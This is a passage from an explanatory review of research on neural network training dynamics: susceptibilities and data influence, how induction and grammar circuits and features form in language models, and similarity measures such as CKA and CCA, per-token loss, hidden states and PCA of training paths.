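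As a check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, which approximate each of a network's internal vectors as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. The clusters also stayed coherent when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities with models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Both results suggest that the clusters reflect patterns in the text that different models learn, but they are weaker evidence about how any one model computes its predictions.

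### When a training example matters

If φ is the loss on example j and the change in the data gives extra weight to example i, the susceptibility measures influence, which is how much that extra weight would change the loss on j. Classical influence functions compute this by inverting the Hessian, but in a degenerate landscape the Hessian can't be inverted without an artificial correction. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) instead uses −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ), where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples. A negative value means that extra weight on example i lowers the loss on example j.

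They predicted that influence would change during a phase transition in the Bayesian sense. Suppose a fraction π of the posterior is near an old solution and the rest near a new one. The covariance is then the average covariance within the two solutions plus

π(1 − π)(aᵢ − bᵢ)(aⱼ − bⱼ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average losses on example i under the old and new solutions. If the transition lowers one loss by 0.8 and the other by 0.4, this extra term is 0.08 when the posterior is evenly split, but only 0.003 when 99% of it is on one side. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign.

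Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the properties of living things. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. Early on, the example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow", since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, "dog" hindered its learning about "sparrow". The influence peaked when the network was learning a new distinction.

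Lee and colleagues tested the influence estimates by removing one example from the data and retraining. The losses on the other examples changed over time much as estimated. Removing an example for only a short period did the most damage when its influence was at its peak.

In Pythia models, the influence of induction tokens on each other began to grow after 128 steps and peaked around step 30,000. The influence of opening and closing brackets on each other was helpful at first and later harmful. In a small language model trained from scratch, giving induction patterns extra weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

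These experiments are strong evidence that the effect of an example depends on when the network sees it, but weaker evidence that Bayesian transitions explain why. The formula describes a posterior split between two solutions, whereas the estimates come from a local posterior around a single checkpoint. Lee and colleagues name the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as the main theoretical gap.

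### Choosing the change in advance

Physical data lets researchers vary a quantity whose meaning they already know. In the first of two experiments in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, a transformer with 15 million weights learned to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. The training data mixed grids with filling probabilities h from 0.35 to 0.6.

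The researchers isolated the part of the susceptibility that comes from critical cells, which must be filled for the path to exist. Its values suggested that the model would learn about paths more easily from sparser grids. When they retrained the model on data biased towards sparse or dense grids, it learned faster from the sparse ones. Neither the loss nor the size of its gradient predicted this as clearly.

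In the second experiment, a transformer simulated colliding particles. Early in training, the susceptibility of the attention heads to stronger collision forces was positive, so more collisions would have raised their expected loss. It turned negative just as the model's error on colliding particles fell rapidly. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat, so the researchers would have missed the change if they hadn't restricted the measurement to the heads. They did not systematically test whether the results depend on the sampler's settings.

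### How far the predictions reach

A susceptibility is a derivative, so it describes only small changes reliably. The three-sample example shows where it breaks down. With nβ = 30, the value Baker and colleagues used, reweighting the samples exactly gives these average component losses:

| Share of new data | Exact average | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 10% | 2.38 | 2.40 |
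| 50% | 2.95 | 4.00 |

The last prediction is impossible, because no sample has a component loss above 3. The safe size of a change depends on how much ΔL varies between samples, so no single percentage is safe for every dataset.

A second limit is that the posterior is local, and a network trained on different data may end up far from the checkpoint. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, points out that susceptibilities are averages over this posterior, not observations of what a network does when training continues. The framework also doesn't address whether the response would be the same if training continued twice from the same checkpoint.

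Truong's experiment shows what such a test could look like, although it didn't measure susceptibilities. Truong trained one-layer transformers on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong continued training three times with different random batches, both with and without a temporary increase in weight decay. After 500 steps, leaving aside stable differences between runs, 93% of the variance in the response came from differences between checkpoints and 7% from chance. After 2,000 steps, the share from checkpoints fell to 53%, so even a perfect measurement of a checkpoint would predict the response much less well at 2,000 steps than at 500.

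The retraining experiments answer part of the objection. Lee and colleagues' influence estimates and the prediction about sparse grids both held up in real training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) ran a similar test on a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores answers so that other models can be trained on the scores. They inverted the response matrix to find new weights for the training examples. As intended, the retrained model judged answers better when style and correctness conflicted. However, all three tests concern losses. None compares an attention head's susceptibility with how that head changes when training continues from the same checkpoint on slightly different data.

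## How do circuits and features form in language models?

Language models form many of their known circuits in the first few percent of training. The components that carry out a computation can keep changing long after the model's performance has levelled off. Researchers found this by looking for the same circuit at successive checkpoints, which only works for behaviours they already know to look for.

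### How to track a circuit

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, covering 300 billion training tokens. In one of their four tasks, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification (IOI). The procedure has five steps:

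1. Choose a metric. For IOI, it is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", before the scores become probabilities.
2. Write a corrupted version of each text that reverses the answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.
3. At each checkpoint, estimate how much each connection between components matters, meaning how far the result would shift if that connection carried its value from the corrupted text. Gradients give an approximate answer for all connections at once.
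4. Search for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other connections carry corrupted values.
5. Test what each head in this circuit does, then compare the circuit's members, their roles and the model's performance across checkpoints.

Because step 3 is approximate, researchers check important components by intervening on them directly. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject-verb agreement, using pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" (is) and "The keys to the cabinet" (are). Let G be the average log-probability of "is" minus that of "are" on the first text, and G′ the same difference on the second. Replacing a component's output on the first text with its average gives G_avg, and replacing it with its output on the second text gives G_swap.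 Then

necessity = (G − G_avg) / G,

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G′).

For example, let G = 3 and G′ = −3. If averaging the output lowers the difference to 1.5, the component is 50% necessary. If swapping the output lowers the difference to 0, the component is 50% sufficient, because the swap moves the prediction halfway to the other verb.

### The bump in the loss

Researchers first tracked circuit formation in language models by studying a bump in the loss curve that occurs when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues found that this was the only point in training where the loss began to fall faster. Over 75% of the models' final in-context learning ability appeared in the same window.

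Losses on single tokens suggested that the models had learned to copy from earlier text. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The bump didn't coincide with any planned change in the training settings, but a common cause was still possible. The models might have learned at that point to combine layers in general, which would have helped induction heads and other mechanisms alike. The change of architecture with which Olsson and colleagues tested the link altered how each head computes its keys:

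k′ₜ = s kₜ + (1 − s) kₜ₋₁,

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key can now include information about the previous token, so an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they barely do otherwise, and deeper models developed it earlier. The gain in one-layer models can't come from combining layers, because they have only one. For some large models, Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints, so two changes appearing at the same time is weaker evidence that they are linked. The in-context learning score also stays constant after the bump, but a different mechanism could be producing it later in training.

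*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) ablated the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output at different training checkpoints of small transformers. In a trained model, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, however, the first-layer heads reduced the loss through that path, so the models used another strategy before they relied on the induction circuit.

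In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that the weights of a simplified transformer stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. They found that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head, and that the time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length. In three models with about a billion weights each, the circuit formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training tokens, according to a companion study cited in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026).

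### Attention to grammar in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) manipulated a structure while it was forming in BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to its adjective and another may link it to its verb. The researchers call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. They measured it by deriving a sentence's grammatical links from the attention weights and counting how many were correct.

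They dated sudden changes in a curve f by finding the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is where the slope increases most over a chosen distance Δ. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the formula can date a break but can't prove that there is one. In BERT, the breaks also appeared with continuous metrics, and when Chen and colleagues replaced training steps with the size of the weights on the horizontal axis.

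The loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 in all three runs. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this period. Accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, jumped soon afterwards.

To find out whether the structure was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the models scored as follows (GLUE tests language understanding after fine-tuning):

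| Attention structure | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Models trained with the attention structure suppressed throughout never showed the abrupt gain in grammar. They instead improved early, around step 6,000, using a different strategy that seems to compete with the attention structure. Briefly suppressing the structure led to a slightly lower loss than normal training, but this advantage faded in longer runs. The worst time to stop suppressing it was while the alternative strategy was forming.

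This is good evidence that grammatical ability normally depends on the earlier attention structure. However, the penalty applies to all attention between linked words, and such words help to predict each other for reasons other than grammar, so some of the damage may come from cutting off useful information. More of this structure also doesn't guarantee better grammar. Promoting it left the BLiMP score unchanged, and among ordinary runs the amount of structure didn't correlate with ability.

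### New components in old roles

The Pythia models solve the indirect object identification (IOI) task in three steps. First, induction heads detect that one name has occurred twice, in most of the models with help from heads that detect repeated tokens. A second group of heads then makes the name-mover heads attend less to that name. Finally, the name-mover heads copy the other name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one. Tigges and colleagues found that name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved at the task.

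Individual heads sometimes lost their roles. One head in Pythia-160M became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Another head, which raises the score of the next item in a series ("Friday" after "Thursday"), lost this function late in training just as a different head gained it. The models' performance stayed roughly stable.

To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured what share of each step's effect came from the expected types of head. This share was generally above 50% at every checkpoint they tested after the circuit had formed, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They took the steps from an analysis of the finished model, so another route could still have contributed part of the effect at earlier checkpoints. They ran this test only on IOI, with 70 example sentences.

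Yao and colleagues saw a similar turnover in Pythia-1B. By step 2,000, or 1.4% of training, the model chose the right verb in 99.0% of pairs. At first, two heads carried information about whether the subject was singular or plural, but a third head later replaced them. The number of neurons (units between an MLP's two weight matrices) needed at the subject's position for 50% necessity and sufficiency fell from about 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. Nearly all of those 21 neurons were also in both larger sets, which suggests a stable core. In the finished model, 18 neurons and one head captured the main route.

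Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked attention heads that help interpret ambiguous words. They compared a model's internal vectors for "lamb" in phrases such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured how well the distances between the vectors predicted human ratings of how related the meanings are. They used all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-14M and 20 of Pythia-410M. Performance jumped at steps 1,000 and 2,000. In the smaller model, two heads in layer 3 began to attend to the clarifying word at about the same time.

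The two heads did different things. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", one still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb". Rivière and Trott also disabled each head's query and key matrices at every checkpoint. Disabling the first head did more harm early in training, while disabling the second did more harm later, a change they call "passing the baton".

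The stability that Tigges and colleagues found may not hold when the training data changes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows OLMo-2-1B over about 4 trillion tokens, at ten checkpoints. The necessity of the model's IOI circuit was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training phase. It fell to 9% to 13% after short final phases with selected data and a falling learning rate. Pythia's training has no such final phase.

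### How to date a feature

Researchers can also track features, which don't have to match any particular head or neuron. Many use the sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier, which approximate an internal vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where the dᵢ are the learned directions, b is a constant vector and only a few of the numbers fᵢ(x) are above zero. People interpret feature i by reading the texts for which fᵢ is largest. If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 12 in one has nothing to do with feature 12 in the next, so they need a way to match them.

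In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) started each autoencoder from the one for the previous checkpoint, which cut the number of steps needed to train later autoencoders to less than a twentieth. For each feature, they took the tokens in context that activate it most in the finished model and measured how similar the model's internal vectors for these tokens were to each other at earlier checkpoints, compared with those for random tokens. In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens were present from the start, while features for broader concepts mostly formed gradually. Because they chose the tokens using the finished model, this measure can't show features that formed and then disappeared.

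A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for all checkpoints. It gives each feature a separate direction dᵢ,ₜ at each checkpoint t but a single activation:

xₜ ≈ bₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,ₜ.

Its training penalises the product of fᵢ and the length of dᵢ,ₜ, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed. Plotting this length across checkpoints shows when the feature appears, grows and fades.

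In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Some features existed in the untrained network and slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. Before then, the models had mainly learned the frequencies of single tokens and pairs, much like the two-layer model in its first stage. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100 features.

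In Pythia-6.9B, features for the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form much earlier than induction features, soon after 2 billion tokens (about step 1,000) in most Pythia models. The dates may differ because the features come from only one layer and describe particular uses of induction, many of which could develop after the basic circuit.

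A feature's presence doesn't show that the model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore estimates how much removing each feature would affect subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divides each effect by that feature's total across the checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, the paper compares checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. The share for a feature that represents the ending "-ans" fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15, while the share for a feature that represents nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", rose from 0.00 to 0.18 to 0.82.

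Accuracy had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, so the model was replacing features for specific tokens with more general ones while its accuracy barely changed. Three checkpoints can't show when this happened. The estimates also use gradients, and Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that these don't guarantee a causal effect.

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness more directly by rebuilding internal vectors from selected concepts and putting them back into the model. Across seven models, keeping the predictions nearly the same took far fewer concepts than rebuilding the vectors accurately. Some features in a dictionary may therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

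### Knowledge that the output doesn't show yet

Dates based on a model's answers can also be too late. The last step in a language model multiplies the final vector h by the unembedding matrix, which has one row w for each token. The token's score is h·w, and between two checkpoints it changes by

Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The score can therefore improve because the rest of the network has changed, because the unembedding has changed, or both.

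He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Learning to Read Out* by training a probe, a simple classifier, on h. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, the probe almost always classified the subject correctly as singular or plural, while the model's verb predictions were still at chance. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can detect information that the model doesn't yet use.

He and colleagues also fitted crosscoders to the unembedding matrix at 32 checkpoints. In three Pythia models, the matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or roughly 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens. Induction heads form in the same period. The prefix-matching test for induction heads uses attention weights, which don't pass through the unembedding, but changes in the matrix could affect in-context learning scores, which use the model's predictions.

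In small models with 31 million weights, He and colleagues changed only the unembedding's learning rate. Raising it from a quarter of its normal value to four times normal moved the median peak of its features from step 128 to step 32. The output also caught up with the probe sooner, and the final losses differed by at most 0.06. Each setting was run only once, so this is early evidence that the step at which an ability appears can depend on how fast the model learns to express it.

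### When the measurement changes and the network doesn't

Ablation can miss a component if another one can do the same job. Suppose one head produces the right answer, and halfway through training a second head forms that can also produce it alone. Ablating the first head then does no harm, even though it still works as before, so a curve of ablation scores would wrongly suggest that it had lost its role. Tigges and colleagues suspect that this kind of self-repair helps keep performance stable, but they didn't test this. Ablating heads for ambiguous words had about 30 times less effect in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M. The larger model has many more heads, and Rivière and Trott attribute the difference partly to overlap between them. Ablating several heads together can reveal such backups.

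Searching the same network for a circuit can also give different results. Bayat Makou (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but carried out the same computation, and even repeated searches on similar tokens found different circuits. A change in a circuit's connections between two checkpoints therefore means little unless it exceeds the variation between repeated searches at one checkpoint.

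As with the S-shaped curves, a strict metric can exaggerate how suddenly an ability appears. Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model gets both verbs right. Up to step 512, their models always preferred the singular verb, so they scored below 2%. Scoring each sentence separately would have given about 50%, and the later rise to over 90% would have looked half as large. The difference in log-probability avoids this problem because it measures partial progress.

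The history measured for a feature depends on the dictionary and on the checkpoints used to fit it. A crosscoder gives each feature the same activation on a text at every checkpoint, so if the network slowly widens a concept, the crosscoder may represent this as one feature fading and another appearing. In the main dictionary that He and colleagues fitted to the unembedding of Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted a dictionary to the same network without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. The period of greatest change was more reliable, falling in the same window in 20 of their 21 Pythia dictionaries.

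## How can a whole training run be summarised?

Tracking a circuit or a feature shows one structure at a time, whereas a summary reduces every checkpoint to a few numbers and can reveal changes nobody expected. The LLC curve is one example. Other summaries compare the network's internal vectors between checkpoints, follow the loss on single tokens, or describe the path of training with a few coordinates or states. These summaries can register changes that don't affect the network's output, and some produce smooth curves with turning points even from random noise.

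### How similar are two checkpoints?

To compare two checkpoints, researchers run both on the same examples and record one layer's outputs in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per example and one column per neuron. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. Comparing the matrices column by column would miss many similarities, because two networks can encode the same information in different combinations of neurons.

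Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) solves this by finding the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, added a step before this: they discarded the directions in which a layer's outputs vary least, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared each layer throughout training with its final version. The layers broadly settled in order from the input upwards, except for the very top layers.

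Raghu and colleagues then stopped updating the lower layers partway through training, one after another. Accuracy on new images improved, which suggests that those layers had nothing important left to learn. Training also took less computation.

Many directions in a layer keep changing long after the network's performance has levelled off. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) found that the 100 directions that stabilised earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least stable ones soon bore no relation to their earlier state. They regard the second group as noise and weight each correlation by how much of the layer's output it accounts for. Correlations of 0.95 and 0.15 average 0.55, but if the first accounts for 90% of the output, the weighted score is 0.87.

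With this weighting, Morcos and colleagues also found that lower layers settle before higher ones in LSTM language models, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In their deeper model, the plain average gave a noticeably different result, so the order in which layers seem to settle depends partly on the score used.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, saw the opposite order in a two-layer LSTM trained on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia, where the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. They suggest that their much larger training set may explain the difference.

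Saphra and Lopez also used similarity to study what the model was learning. They trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict a property of the next word, such as its part of speech or the article it came from. After each of 50 passes through the training data, they compared the language model with the finished taggers. Even two language models with different seeds reached a similarity of only about 0.64, so that is a realistic upper limit for these comparisons.

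In the layers that combine information across words, the language model was most similar to a part-of-speech tagger. Its similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns parts of speech before topics. However, its similarity to the topic tagger stayed below its similarity to a tagger trained on randomly shuffled topics, so similarity does not simply measure how much the model knows about a property.

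### Linear CKA

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of either layer. This seems reasonable, since the next layer could undo the transformation. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that such a score becomes meaningless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, because in general all such layers then get the same score. They proposed linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead:

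CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a layer has one neuron, whose values on three examples are X = (−1, 0, 1).

- **Y = (−2, 0, 2).** Here YᵀX = 4, XᵀX = 2 and YᵀY = 8, so CKA = 16/16 = 1. Doubling every value makes no difference.
- **Y = (1, −2, 1).** Here YᵀX = −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so CKA = 0.

In the second case X completely determines Y, since each value in Y equals 3x² − 2 for the corresponding x in X. Linear CKA does not detect this because the relation isn't linear.

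Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the same examples relative to each other. Rotating the arrangement or changing its overall size does not affect the score, but stretching it in one direction does. Researchers can compute CKA for one layer between every pair of checkpoints and display the results as a grid. A block of high values suggests a period in which the layer changed little, and the edge of a block suggests a transition.

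Kornblith and colleagues tested the scores on ten image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one in the same position. CKA identified it 99.3% of the time, and the versions of CCA only 1.4% to 15.1% of the time. But on transformers all the scores passed, so CKA's advantage there is much less clear.

### When CKA changes and the function doesn't

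Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a group of examples far enough in one direction can make CKA very low, even if the next layer ignores that direction. Moving a single example can be enough. For instance, a layer might have one neuron whose values on 1,000 examples are typically about 1 in size. Adding a second neuron that is 0 on every example except one, where it is 100, gives a CKA of only about 0.10 between the old layer and the new one. If the next layer gives the second neuron a weight of zero, the network's predictions do not change.

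Language models do produce such outliers. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) discard the first few tokens of every document, and any others with extremely large vectors, before measuring anything. Otherwise, the growth of a few large vectors during training could look like a change in the whole layer.

CKA can also fall without any outliers. Suppose two networks contain the same two uncorrelated features, but the first feature has M times the variance of the second in one network, and the second has M times the variance of the first in the other. The CKA between the networks is then 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for M = 10 and 0.02 for M = 100. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives the same expression for two representations related by an invertible linear map.

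Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite error. Removing the low-variance directions from a representation barely affected CKA, but a probe trained on what remained was much less accurate. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) checked how well several scores match differences in what probes can extract from BERT. Weighted CCA did worse than CKA on both language tasks, so this error is not a reason to go back to CCA.

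Model stitching tests function more directly. Researchers feed the output of one network's layer into the later layers of another through a small trained connection, then measure how well the combined network performs. In experiments on image classifiers, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that stitching results can differ substantially from CKA. An edge in a CKA grid is therefore a good place to look for a transition, but researchers need a test like stitching to establish that the network's computation changed.

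### Loss on single tokens

The loss doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the network's predictions. But it is an average over tokens, so it can hide large changes on a few of them. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on a new ability, and the loss on them drops from 5 to 1 within a few hundred steps. The average falls by only 0.04. If the loss on another 1% rises by 4 at the same time, the average doesn't change at all. Olsson and colleagues saw the loss fall on some tokens and rise on others when their models began to copy names from earlier text.

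Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied predictions of individual tokens in OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. They compared models of different sizes at the same perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. At a given perplexity, the loss was falling most on roughly the same tokens, whatever the size of the model. The loss on the other tokens stagnated or showed double descent, where it rose for a while before falling again.

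Early in training, all the models learned to give a higher probability to text that is grammatical but contains made-up content. Only the larger models eventually learned to make such text less probable, so a researcher who looked only at small models would have missed this later change.

Xia and colleagues also found that perplexity predicted in-context learning on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of model size. The average loss is therefore a good measure of how far a model has progressed, though it doesn't show which predictions are changing.

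Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, recorded a loss curve for each of one million tokens of unseen text in five training runs. For each token, they measured the final loss, when the model learned the token, how much the loss fluctuated, how far it rose again after falling (forgetting), and how much the curve varied between runs.

The models learned frequent tokens earlier, predicted them better in the end and were less likely to forget them. These effects were stronger when the token often followed the words just before it. The loss on many individual tokens rose or fell suddenly, often at similar points in different runs, so these changes were not just noise. Chang and colleagues describe training as the early learning of common n-grams followed by slow improvement on rare ones. This description agrees with the first two stages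 that researchers had found in the two-layer transformer from its LLC curve.

Researchers can also choose tokens that test a specific kind of knowledge. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared the probabilities of correct and incorrect word forms, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations such as "book clubs", in which "book" would be correct.

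In Pythia models, the probabilities were flat at first and began to rise before 100 million training tokens. They levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, and by then the correct forms were about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect ones. The vectors for the test words stabilised only after 100 billion tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that the models learn word forms before meanings.

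The reported timing is convincing for word forms but not for meanings. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues compared each word's vector with its final version, which measures when the vector stops changing. A vector can keep changing while its relations to other words, and so its meaning, stay the same. In Rivière and Trott's tests on ambiguous words, performance jumped far earlier, at about 2 and 4 billion tokens.

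### Hidden states

In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) summarised training with statistics of the weights, such as their mean, variance and overall size. They trained each network many times with different seeds and fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences of statistics.

A hidden Markov model assumes that at each checkpoint t the run is in one of K states, sₜ, which nobody observes directly. Each state has its own typical range of statistics zₜ, and the next state depends only on the current one. The probability of a whole sequence is

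p(s₁) p(z₁|s₁) × Πₜ p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁) p(zₜ|sₜ),

where the product runs from the second checkpoint to the last. Fitting the model means finding the probabilities that make the observed statistics as likely as possible. The researcher then works out which state each checkpoint was most likely in, and draws a map of the routes that different runs took.

Hu and colleagues applied this method to grokking tasks, image classifiers and language models that predict hidden words. They interpret the states as phases of training. Some runs went through "detour" states that others avoided, and the runs with detours took longer to converge. The detour states are therefore linked to something that can be measured without the model that defines them.

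A state without such a link is harder to interpret. A hidden Markov model has only discrete states, so it divides even a gradual change into steps. If the size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, a five-state hidden Markov model could split that growth into five phases. The weights can also change without affecting the network's function, as when a ReLU unit is rescaled.

### A shared path through the space of predictions

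Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) avoided the second problem by comparing predictions instead of weights. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, they measured the distance between two networks, or two checkpoints, as

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c)),

where pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to class c for image n, and N is the number of images. The distance is zero if all the probabilities agree. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, that image contributes 0.067 to the average.

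Mao and colleagues then looked for a small number of coordinates that approximately reproduce these distances. A few coordinates were enough for image classifiers with many different architectures, sizes, optimisers and starting weights. The networks all trained along nearly the same low-dimensional surface. Different architectures took distinguishable paths on it, and larger networks moved faster than smaller ones along similar paths.

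Part of this similarity is unavoidable. Most networks start by giving every class about the same probability and end by giving nearly all of it to the correct class, so their paths start and end in almost the same places. But Mao and colleagues also started some networks from very different predictions, and these approached the solution along a similar surface. Networks whose predictions follow the same path may still use different internal algorithms.

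### A random walk looks low-dimensional too

Researchers often apply principal component analysis to the weights of all the checkpoints in a single run. *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that training does not necessarily follow a simple path even if two or three components explain most of the variance.

Consider a walk in which every step is random and independent of the others, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. Random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between two points on the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. Principal component analysis depends only on these distances. It therefore gives nearly the same result for every such walk. On a long walk of T steps, the position along component k follows the curve

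cos(πkt/T),

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component accounts for 61%, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, which makes 83% in total, although the walk has no preferred direction at all.

The curves are also misleadingly regular. The second component turns around once, halfway through, and plotting it against the first gives a parabola. The third turns twice. Someone who placed a stage boundary at every turning point would find stages in pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the weights of real image classifiers produce similar curves, with similar shares of the variance in each component.

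These plots can't show whether training is a random walk. The argument also doesn't explain the result of Mao and colleagues, because independent walks in a high-dimensional space go in unrelated directions, and a few coordinates would not describe many of them. For a single run, researchers can apply the same analysis to simulated random walks and compare the results.

### Predictability and phase diagrams in Pythia

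In a pure random walk, recent steps contain no information about future ones. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, measured how far this is true of real training. One of their measures is the share of weights that keep moving in the same direction, up or down, as in the latest update. For a random walk it would be about 50%. Another measure is

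‖(I − P)Δw‖ / ‖Δw‖,

where Δw is the next movement of the weights and P projects onto the directions of the last five updates. The ratio is 0 if the next movement is a combination of recent ones, and close to 1 for a random walk in many dimensions.

These measures were applied to Pythia models with 70 to 410 million weights, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Biases and normalisation weights were more predictable than the large weight matrices at every checkpoint. In Pythia-70M, the weights in these matrices soon began to reverse direction more often than they continued in it. This differs from both a random walk and steady progress along a simple path.

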